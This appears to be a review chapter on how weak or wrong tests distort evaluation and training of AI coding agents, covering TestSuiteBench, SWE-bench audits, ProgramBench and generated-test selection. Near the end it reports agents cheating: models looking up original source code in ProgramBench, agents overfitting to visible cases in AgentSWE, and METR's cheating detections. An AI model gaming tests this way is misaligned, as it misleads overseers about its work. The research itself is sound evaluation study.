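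New assertions didn't change fault detection at all in the suites built for coverage. The researchers say this is because the assertions leave the test inputs as they were, but the inputs also stayed the same in the suites that improved, so that can't be the reason. The unchanged figures look more like an error in the analysis than a finding about coverage.

The 1% to 2% figure is also uncertain. The plain prompt came from Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, who had removed failing tests before measuring anything. If Hamidi and colleagues did the same on faulty programs, they discarded the tests that had detected a fault. They don't say whether they did.

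These rates are for the hardest faults, and most of the models' mistakes were easy to expose. Still, the results for corrected oracles are discouraging. Even with an input that triggered the fault and a description of the right behaviour, the model detected on average only about a quarter of the triggered faults.

### TestSuiteBench: faults that each break one requirement

Ordinary mutants can't represent a rule the programmer forgot, and real bugs are scarce. In TestSuiteBench, a benchmark from October 2026, a coding agent wrote the faults, each designed to break one stated requirement. For the voucher method, such a mutant would be a correct program with the check for used vouchers removed.

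The benchmark contains 165 open-source command-line applications, written mainly in Rust, Go, C and C++. An agent receives a written specification of one application, without its code, and has to produce a complete test suite. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, built it as follows:

1. They took the programs and reference tests from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software. An agent had written those tests from each project's own tests and from the program's observed behaviour. The researchers removed unreliable tests and dropped 35 of the 200 programs.
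2. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol turned each set of reference tests into a specification. The median length is about 5,600 words, in 23 sections.
3. For each section, agents picked out behaviours that particular reference tests check, and altered the program to break them. The researchers kept a mutant only if its target test caught it and no more than 20% of the other tests did. There are 74 mutants per application on average, and exactly one reference test catches 73% of them.
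4. Agents wrote programs and tests from the specification. Where they failed because the text was unclear or wrong, an agent revised it, and the cycle repeated until the specification was to blame for fewer than 5% of the failing tests. The researchers then checked the material by hand.

A suite's mutation score counts only valid tests, because an agent could otherwise score 100% with a test that always fails. Each agent also wrote a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran that program against the reference tests.

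| Model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests its own program passed | Cost of a test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

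Nearly half of the faulty programs therefore passed the best agent's test suites, even though 96% of the tests in them were valid. A team that looked only at the validity rate would miss this problem. Pooling the suites from Opus 5, Sol and Gemini raised the share of mutants caught to only 59%, so the three agents mostly missed the same faults.

Many of the misses came from inputs that the tests didn't cover. For example, the specification for ast-grep, a code search tool, allows a search to cover several files, and one mutant ignored the second file. Opus 5 caught this mutant with a two-file test, but Sol missed it because it tested only one file at a time. Other misses came from assertions that were too weak. One mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell and still passed Opus 5's test, which checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

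### Suite size, effort and access to the program

Agents that wrote more tests usually caught more mutants, but suite size can't be the whole explanation. Opus 5's suites were only about 9% smaller than the reference suites on average, and they still missed 44.5% of the mutants. Sol's suites were 80% smaller on average. Long specifications caused more trouble for Sol than for Opus 5.

Sol's test suites caught more mutants when it reasoned more. On the lowest reasoning setting, a suite cost $0.45 and caught 31.3% of the mutants. The default setting caught 37.7%, and the highest caught 46.5% at $2.40 a suite. The researchers didn't try simply asking Sol for five times as many tests, which would have separated the effect of suite size from that of reasoning.

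In another experiment, Sol received the compiled reference program along with the specification, so it could run the program to get any expected result. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score hardly changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Most of Sol's expected results were already correct without the program, but its tests didn't cover enough of the inputs that would expose faults.

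This seems to contradict Hamidi and colleagues, whose suites reached many faults and then accepted the wrong result, but the two experiments gave the models very different material. In TestSuiteBench, the agents had a detailed specification and no faulty code to copy from. This removed much of the oracle problem, so the main difficulty was choosing inputs. Most projects don't have such a detailed specification. When the researchers replaced the specifications of 30 applications with the developers' own documentation, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the documentation doesn't mention some of the behaviour that the mutants break.

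Some agents tried to check their own test suites without being told to. For 149 of the 165 applications, Opus 5 wrote a program to run its tests on, but it made mutants for only 33, and Sol made no mutants at all. Since Opus 5 also wrote far more tests, its higher score doesn't show that the mutants helped.

### How far to trust the 55%

Both the specifications and the mutants came from the reference tests. The reference suite catches every mutant because the researchers discarded any that it missed. Another suite of equal quality, with a slightly different choice of cases, would score below 100%. Nobody measured how far below, because no person wrote a suite for comparison. The developer-written suites that Paul and Holmes examined also had gaps, so a skilled tester might fall well short of a perfect score.

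An agent helped write the reference tests by observing what each program does, so bugs in the program could become requirements in the specification. Egashira and colleagues accept this risk in order to build the benchmark at scale. They removed the obvious cases, such as tests that expected a crash at a particular line of the source code.

The mutants are also harder to catch than a typical bug. The average mutant fails its target test and only 0.2% of the other reference tests. The researchers wanted each fault to isolate a single requirement, and they acknowledge that real faults may differ. So a 55% score doesn't mean Opus 5's tests would miss 45% of the bugs in an ordinary project.

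Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". They base this on scores of about 92% for programs and 50% to 56% for tests, which are on different scales. A program that follows the specification passes many reference tests its author never thought of, while a test suite catches a narrow fault only if somebody thought of that case. The applications are also public, so an agent may have remembered parts of the original code when it rebuilt them. Still, the agents' programs failed about 8% of the reference tests, so there were mistakes for a good suite to find.

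The benchmark included no hand-built tool. EvoSuite, Randoop and Pynguin all need existing code, and none handles Rust, Go or C++, so they couldn't have attempted the main task. A comparison would be possible in the version where the agent also gets the reference program. A fuzzer could run that program on thousands of inputs and record its outputs as regression oracles, and the resulting test suite would be scored on the same mutants on which Sol scored 38.1%.

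## What weak or wrong tests do to benchmarks of code-writing systems

Most benchmarks for code-writing systems count a program as correct if it passes a test suite, so errors in the suite carry over into the published scores. Suppose a benchmark turns the shop's voucher fault into a task. A model receives the code and a complaint that customers can use a voucher twice, and has to repair `redeem()`. A hidden test redeems the same voucher twice on one basket and requires the second call to return the full total.

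One model's repair keeps a separate list of used vouchers for each basket, so a customer can reuse a voucher on the next order. The test accepts this wrong repair, which is a false pass. Another model's repair throws an exception on the second call. This is reasonable because the complaint didn't specify what should happen instead, but the test rejects it, which is a false fail.

### How test errors change a score

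Let *p* be the share of a system's programs that are really correct. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts, and *b* the false-fail rate, which is the share of correct programs that it rejects. Accepted programs are then a mixture of correct and wrong ones:

observed score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

With *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, the scores look like this:

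| True share of correct programs | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 86% | 86% |
| 100% | 95% |

The two kinds of error cancel out at *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), here about 86%. Systems below that point score too high, and those above it score too low. We can also write the formula as *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*), which shows that every real difference shrinks by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*. Here the factor is 0.65, so the ten points between a true 50% and a true 60% become 6.5. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to three points. A ten-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a 6.5-point gap is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

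If the tests have the same error rates for both systems, the better system still scores higher on average. But the rates can differ. A system with a true score of 60% whose mistakes are easy to catch (*a* = 0.10) would score 61%. One with a true score of 50% and subtler mistakes (*a* = 0.30) would score 62.5% and rank higher.

### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers first showed how often wrong code passes tests by using short exercises. In 2023 the EvalPlus project added generated tests to HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), EvalPlus increased the number of tests 80-fold and showed that the original tests were insufficient.

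SWE-bench, also from 2023, uses larger tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a problem, called an issue, and writes a set of changes to the code, called a patch. Two groups of hidden tests grade the patch. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which checks that the patch hasn't broken other parts of the program. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

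The tests come from the change that originally fixed the issue. The developer who wrote that change wanted to confirm that one repair worked, and had no reason to think about hundreds of other attempts. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two early audits. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches from an agent that used GPT-4 were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the accepted patches from three systems were wrong.

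Yu and colleagues searched harder and found more. Their system strengthens the tests for each task in four steps:

1. A model writes extra tests from the issue, the reference patch (the original human repair) and the existing tests. It then loosens any new test that depends on details of the reference patch.
2. Program analysis identifies the code that affects, or depends on, the changed lines. The model adds tests for any of that code that no test runs.
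3. The model writes mutants of the reference patch that pass the original tests. Three model judgements decide by majority whether each mutant is really wrong.
4. If a wrong mutant passes, the model writes a test to catch it. If a correct mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they could not handle a password stored as a number. All 25 failed a new test that used one.

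The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. An earlier attempt to add tests, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

The 19.8% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, so it has to be converted to get *a*, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. Thirty systems with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which the original tests rejected 3,959. If all of those were wrong, adding the 2,184 wrong patches that the tests accepted gives a total of 6,143, of which the tests accepted 36%. If some of the 3,959 were correct, the false-pass rate was higher.

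This assumes that the new tests are right, and some were not at first. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests required patches to share some peculiarity of the reference patch, even though the system had two automatic steps to prevent this. They corrected the tests before calculating the results above. They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject. Excluding the new tests for those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683 and the estimate of *a* to about 30%.

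### Correct programs that fail

Researchers have focused on false fails more recently, partly because they are harder to prove. A wrong program that passes is clear evidence of a weak test, but a program that fails may be wrong itself, so someone has to read the issue and decide what it allows.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked functions that the issue didn't mention. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

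In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a working repair that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another task, the original change fixed three issues, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the unreviewed tasks. Even that minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If models could solve those 82 only by luck or inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

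Prior knowledge of the tasks also mattered. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed some of them, but another model and then people checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

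Contamination therefore changes the false-fail rate *b* as well as *p*, the share of programs that are correct. A model that remembers the name a test expects will pass, while the test rejects correct repairs that use other names. Suppose two systems both write 70% correct programs and face a false-pass rate of 0.30. If the first has a false-fail rate of 0.05 because it has seen the answers, and the second has 0.15, they score 75.5% and 68.5%, a seven-point difference due entirely to memory.

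Because engineers are expensive, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to detect overly strict tests with two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model reads a task's description and tests, but not the reference patch, then judges whether every reasonable repair by a competent developer would pass and gives a score from 1 to 4. A task counts as too strict if both models give it at least 3. In one task, a date field must not crash when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the description.

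The pair correctly flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier reviews had classified as having overly strict tests, and wrongly flagged 4% of those classified as good. Across whole benchmarks, it flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark.

These percentages come from an imperfect test, but we can correct them by solving the formula for *p*. The pair caught 97% of the known cases from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-bench Pro. After correcting for these misses and for false flags, the true shares would be about 21% and 42%, respectively. These figures are still rough, because Aggarwal and Hu could measure false flags only on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks with known answers were also clear cases on which reviewers agreed, so the pair probably makes more mistakes on less clear tasks.

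They also checked whether the rejected patches were correct. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions against them. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to raise some systems' scores by 12 percentage points. But loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so some of the 61% are probably wrong.

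If we nevertheless take this result and the one from Yu and colleagues at face value, we can estimate both error rates for SWE-bench Verified. The two groups' lists of the 30 best systems may differ slightly, but their average scores are nearly the same. About 8,860 of the accepted patches were correct, and about 1,330 correct patches failed, so *b* is around 13%. That leaves about 4,810 wrong patches, of which the tests accepted 2,184, so *a* is around 45%. The average true score would then be 68%, not far from the observed 74%, because the errors partly offset each other. But the measured differences between systems would be less than half the real ones, so a ten-point lead would show up as about four points.

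### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, a blogger who had audited 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks argued against the switch in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The post describes many tests as barely checking the feature in question. In one task, the tests require the wrong answer. The project's developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and written tests to match. They later corrected the tests, but the benchmark includes the earlier version. The audit relied heavily on Claude's reading of each task, so its counts are less convincing than examples like this one, which anyone can check.

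OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reached a similar conclusion. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

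Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept almost anything. Others have tests so strict that a model can pass only by guessing or remembering the expected details.

The audits disagree about which error is more common. The blogger most often found weak tests, while OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the tasks. The company Datacurve also found mostly false fails. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 tasks and had a model judge the patches. The benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. At those rates, a system that solves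 60% of the tasks would score 49%. Datacurve sells its own benchmark, DeepSWE, as the more reliable alternative and used only 30 tasks, so its figures need independent confirmation.

Yu and colleagues also found weak tests in SWE-bench Pro. On 150 of its tasks, their stronger tests lowered the average score by 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. So a benchmark can be difficult for models and still have weak tests.

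### What maintainers would accept

Even a perfect test suite checks only behaviour, but maintainers also care about how a patch is written. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told who had written which.

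The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had adopted all of them. METR therefore divided the models' results by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the benchmark.

This half includes patches that failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but also patches that the maintainers rejected for clumsy style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so it isn't an estimate of false passes. A human developer would normally revise the patch after such comments, whereas the models had one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write tidier code. Still, the result shows that a system that scores 60% can't necessarily finish 60%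 of a project's issues unaided.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would merge a failed patch for only one of those issues. That seems to conflict with the 61% that Aggarwal and Hu report. The results differ partly because a maintainer may refuse a correct repair for its style, and partly because the 61% refers only to tasks whose tests both judges had flagged as too strict. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since METR's sample is small, but its result is another reason to treat the 61% as a high estimate.

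### ProgramBench: an agent writes the tests

SWE-bench uses tests written by developers. Other benchmark builders now have models write the tests, which makes larger tasks possible. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent may choose any language and design, so tests of individual functions would be useless. Of the 200 projects, 59 had no tests, and most of the others had mainly unit tests.

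An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore wrote tests that call the whole program:

1. It reads the source code, documentation and existing tests, tries out the program, and turns what it observes into assertions about printed output, exit codes and files.
2. It measures which lines of the original program the tests run, and writes more tests for the rest.
3. A checking program flags weak assertions. Examples are a test that checks only whether the program ended normally, or one that looks for a very short piece of text in the output. The agent has to revise these tests.
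4. The researchers discard every test that does not pass consistently on the original program, and every test that a trivially wrong dummy program also passes.

One test the agent wrote, for the compression tool zstd, compresses a file of random bytes and confirms that zstd's integrity check accepts the result. It then changes one byte in the middle of the compressed file and requires the integrity check to fail.

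The feedback in steps 2 and 3 made a large difference. The agent produced about 28 tests per program when it had to write a complete suite from a single prompt, and a median of 750 when it could keep measuring coverage. Checking for weak assertions cut the share of tests that the dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the researchers then removed the remaining tests that it passed. Four models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their order stayed the same. This fits the formula, since weak tests distort a ranking only if they favour some systems more than others.

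On a sample of 100 programs, the generated suites covered 79.7% of lines on average, and the developers' own suites covered 56.8%. That comparison favors the agent because few of the developers had tried to test the whole program. On 12 projects that did have whole-program tests, the developers' suites covered 66.1% and the generated ones 62.2%. Coverage doesn't measure how many faults the tests would catch, and a dummy program is the easiest fault to catch. The researchers accept that a program may pass every test and still differ from the original on other inputs.

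Yang and colleagues argue that the tests can hardly be too strict, because the agent can run the original program and see what it does. They audited the tests and found none that used an undocumented option. In five tasks, a correct copy might differ from the original in details such as the last digits of a calculation, but they found no test that checked such details. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, which is hidden from the agent taking the benchmark, so some tests may depend on behaviour that the second agent is unlikely to discover. Yang and colleagues regard this as part of the difficulty. The original program's bugs also count as correct behaviour, so the benchmark would mark a copy without them as wrong, even though a developer might prefer it.

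ProgramBench counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test. This limits false passes, but a single faulty test can reject a correct program. The median task has 770 tests. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, independently of the others, a correct program would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. Adding tests therefore lowers the false-pass rate *a* but, unless the tests are almost perfect, raises the false-rejection rate *b*.

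Some faulty tests did remain, and any one of them could have made a perfect copy lose its point. When Egashira and colleagues reused the suites for TestSuiteBench, they removed tests that needed the internet, used too many resources or gave different results on repeated runs. This shrank the suites by an average of 5.7% across the 165 tasks they kept.

When ProgramBench was released in May 2026, none of the nine models tested solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A GPT model solved the first task a week later, according to an interview in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks John Yang ProgramBench*. The 95% measure is less strict but also less sensitive to a few bad tests, so both measures are useful.

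Good tests do not prevent every false pass, because a copy of the original program would pass any behavioural test. In trials with internet access, three stronger models broke the rules on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. Nine models used as judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so the researchers cut off internet access instead of trying to detect cheating.

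### Safeguards and their limits

Benchmark builders have four main ways to check generated tests, and each catches a different kind of mistake.

| Safeguard | Mistakes it catches | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reference program | Wrong expected results | Missing inputs, and results that are only one of several right answers |
| Several independent solutions | Tests that fit only one solution | Errors that all the solutions share |
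| Mutants | Tests that accept wrong programs | Faults unlike any of the mutants |
| Human audit | Requirements that the task doesn't state | Whatever the reviewers overlook |

Competitive programming offers the best supply of independent solutions, because thousands of people attempt each problem. DeepMind used such solutions to add tests to CodeContests, a benchmark it published with its AlphaCode system in 2022. A program altered existing test inputs, for example by changing a number slightly, ran 30 correct solutions on each new input, and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. The researchers also dropped problems with too few tests. After both changes, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4% in small samples that they checked by hand.

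A simple program produced those inputs, but the same check works on inputs from a language model. If a problem allows several right answers, however, correct solutions will disagree and the builder loses the input. Most software projects also have only one finished version, so Yu and colleagues had a model write alternative patches to look for overly strict tests. These patches are less independent than solutions by 30 people, which may be why 53 tasks still needed correction by hand.

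Human audits also have a mixed record. Three engineers had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, but later reviewers still found many faults. The later reviewers had the advantage of seeing where strong models kept failing, so they could look for the reason. Audits may therefore have to continue after a benchmark's release, as new systems produce solutions that its builders didn't think of.

The reference program is the most powerful of the four safeguards. Liang and colleagues distinguish running a trusted reference, which supplies an expected result, from running the program under test, which shows only what that program does. An agent that writes tests for ProgramBench runs FFmpeg and records the output, so it doesn't need to work out what FFmpeg should print. EvoSuite's oracles also record a program's present behaviour, but here that is the right approach because the task is to reproduce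 that behaviour.

In SWE-bench, the reference patch is only one of several acceptable repairs, so its output can be more specific than the task requires. Liang and colleagues give the example of sorting records with equal keys. A reference program puts these records in some order, and a test that copies this order will reject other correct programs unless the task requires it. Someone who builds tests from a reference program must therefore record only the results that the task determines, or specify the other results in the task.

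A reference program supplies a test's expected output but not its input. With a reference program as their oracle, the suites that Hamidi and colleagues built would have caught every fault they triggered, but they triggered fewer than 40% of the hard faults on average. The other faulty programs would still have passed, because no test used an input on which they go wrong. Consistent with this, Egashira and colleagues found that access to the original program hardly helped an agent's tests catch more mutants.

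Generated tests are safer in a benchmark based on an existing program than in the development of new software. When an agent misreads the existing program's manual and writes a wrong assertion, the program fails the test and the builder discards the test. The remaining errors are mostly gaps in coverage, which the builder can reduce by adding inputs. A shop writing its first voucher system has no correct `redeem()` to run, so if the agent misreads the rules and expects a used voucher to work again on the next order, the shop can't catch the mistake this way.

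## What happens when one system writes both the code and its tests

When a coding agent writes both a shop's voucher system and its tests, the same misreading can end up in both. For example, the agent might take the rule "each voucher works only once" to mean once per basket. It may then write a test that redeems a voucher on one basket and checks that the discount applies again on a second. The code passes the test, and customers can use the same voucher on every order.

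Suppose a programmer has a 20% chance of misreading the rule in this way, and a colleague who writes the tests without seeing the code has the same chance. If their mistakes are independent, both misread it 4% of the time, so the tests miss one in five of the programmer's misreadings. If a single agent reads the rule once and uses that reading for both the code and the tests, both are wrong 20% of the time, and the tests miss every such misreading.

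Konstantinou and colleagues found that showing a model its own faulty code makes its tests worse. But starting a new session without the code doesn't make errors in the tests fully independent of errors in the code, because the same model is still interpreting the same ambiguous sentence.

### How shared errors change a ranking

On a benchmark, shared misreadings raise the false-pass rate *a* of the system that wrote the tests. Suppose system A writes correct programs 50% of the time and system B 60%, and the tests wrongly reject 5% of correct programs from either. The formula for measured scores then gives these results:

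| Who wrote the tests | False-pass rates | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone unrelated to both | 0.30 for both | 62.5% | 69% |
| A | 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B | 72.5% | 69% |
| B | 0.30 for A, 0.50 for B | 62.5% | 77% |

If A wrote the tests, A ranks first even though it is the weaker system. This happens whenever A's false-pass rate is above 0.43. The example also leaves out tests that reject correct programs, such as one that expects a used voucher to work again. These tests can reject more of B's programs because B writes more correct ones.

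A benchmark builder can cause the same problem by generating tests with a model closely related to one being evaluated. A Claude model wrote the tests for ProgramBench, but the benchmark avoids most of this problem because the expected results came from the original programs. The choice of test inputs could still favour other Claude models if they overlook the same cases as the model that wrote the tests.

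### Why separate attempts repeat a mistake

People also make the same mistakes as one another. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, which involves some awkward geometry. Different people's versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

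Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 initial test cases. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the same few bugs appeared across different agents and languages.

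### Choosing among a model's own solutions

A model can write many solutions to one exercise and use its own tests to choose among them. CodeT, which Microsoft researchers published in 2022, did this with Codex. It ran every solution on every test, grouped the solutions that passed the same tests, and scored each group by multiplying its number of solutions by the number of tests they passed. When only one answer per exercise was allowed, taking it from the highest-scoring group raised the share of HumanEval exercises that Codex solved from 47% to 66%.

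CodeT's method of choosing by agreement works when wrong solutions are wrong in different ways. Suppose a model writes 100 versions of `redeem()`, and 60 of them misread the rule as once per basket. If 30 of its 50 tests of the rule make the same mistake and the other 20 are correct, the wrong group scores 60 × 30 = 1,800 and the right group scores 40 × 20 = 800. CodeT would then always submit a wrong solution, although a random choice would be right 40% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, CodeT would always submit a correct one. Choosing by agreement therefore does better than a random choice only if the model's most common reading of the rule is correct.

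Majority voting also relies on agreement, so it gives some idea of how much shared errors limit the benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems, and groups of solutions voted on each test case. Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the solutions came from one model. The calculation treats every test case as equally difficult, so some of the shortfall may come from hard cases that any programmer might get wrong.

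The launch programs gained more from voting. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, while groups failed on an average of 131. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have averaged less than one failure in a million, so shared errors eliminated about a third of the possible benefit.

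### When passing the tests becomes the goal

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned a reward. If a program earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, correct programs earn 1 − *b* on average and wrong ones earn *a*. The model learns from the difference, 1 − *a* − *b*. Weak or wrong tests reduce that difference.

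With generated tests, wrong programs can pass more often than correct ones. If a model misreads the voucher rule 60% of the time, both in its programs and in its tests, a wrong program passes 60% of the time and a correct one only 40%. Training on these results then makes the misreading more common. If the updated model also writes the next round of tests, the misreading will be more common in those tests too. If CodeT selects a wrong program, the error affects only that exercise, whereas a trained model may repeat the mistake in later tasks.

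A coding agent that keeps revising a program to pass visible tests can have a similar problem, even though the model doesn't change. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, measured this on 25 tasks in which a coding agent builds or improves another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent sees its scores on a few cases, and the researchers grade the finished product on hidden ones.

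In the five tasks that involved raising an agent's benchmark score, the finished versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Both sets came from the same pool, so the hidden cases were the same kind of problem. The researchers kept whichever version had the best visible score, which favours lucky runs and explains part of the gap. But systems also sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task it represents, and in 14 of these 25 runs the coding agents had fitted their work to the visible cases. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

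The gap was wider when the coding agents had to build something from scratch. Eleven runs ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. This comparison is less even, because each task had only two visible cases and the researchers designed the hidden ones to include requirements that those two left out. However, the written instructions included all of these requirements.

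Hiding every case would not have helped. In a smaller experiment on two of the tasks, agents averaged 0 points on one and 4.2 on the other with no visible cases, compared with 34.3 and 33.5 with two visible cases. Showing four cases brought no further improvement.

### Whether an agent's own tests improve its repairs

Coding agents often write tests while repairing software, but the tests don't necessarily lead to more successful repairs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 created test files for only 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models differ in other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them and compared each model's results under the different instructions.

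| Model | New instruction | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from testing. Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 percentage points, and errors in the benchmark's tests make real differences look smaller. Agents told not to create test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code, so the result only concerns the value of new test files.

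The files may have made so little difference because they contained about five times as many print statements as assertions. The agents apparently used the files mainly to see what the code did, which can help locate a fault but doesn't check whether a repair is right.

Better tests didn't help when an agent treated a single test as its target. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) took an agent that writes its own test for each bug and replaced that step with each of three specialised test generators in turn. On 100 tasks, the agent solved 74 with its own tests and 71, 71 and 73 with the others, differences small enough to be due to chance.

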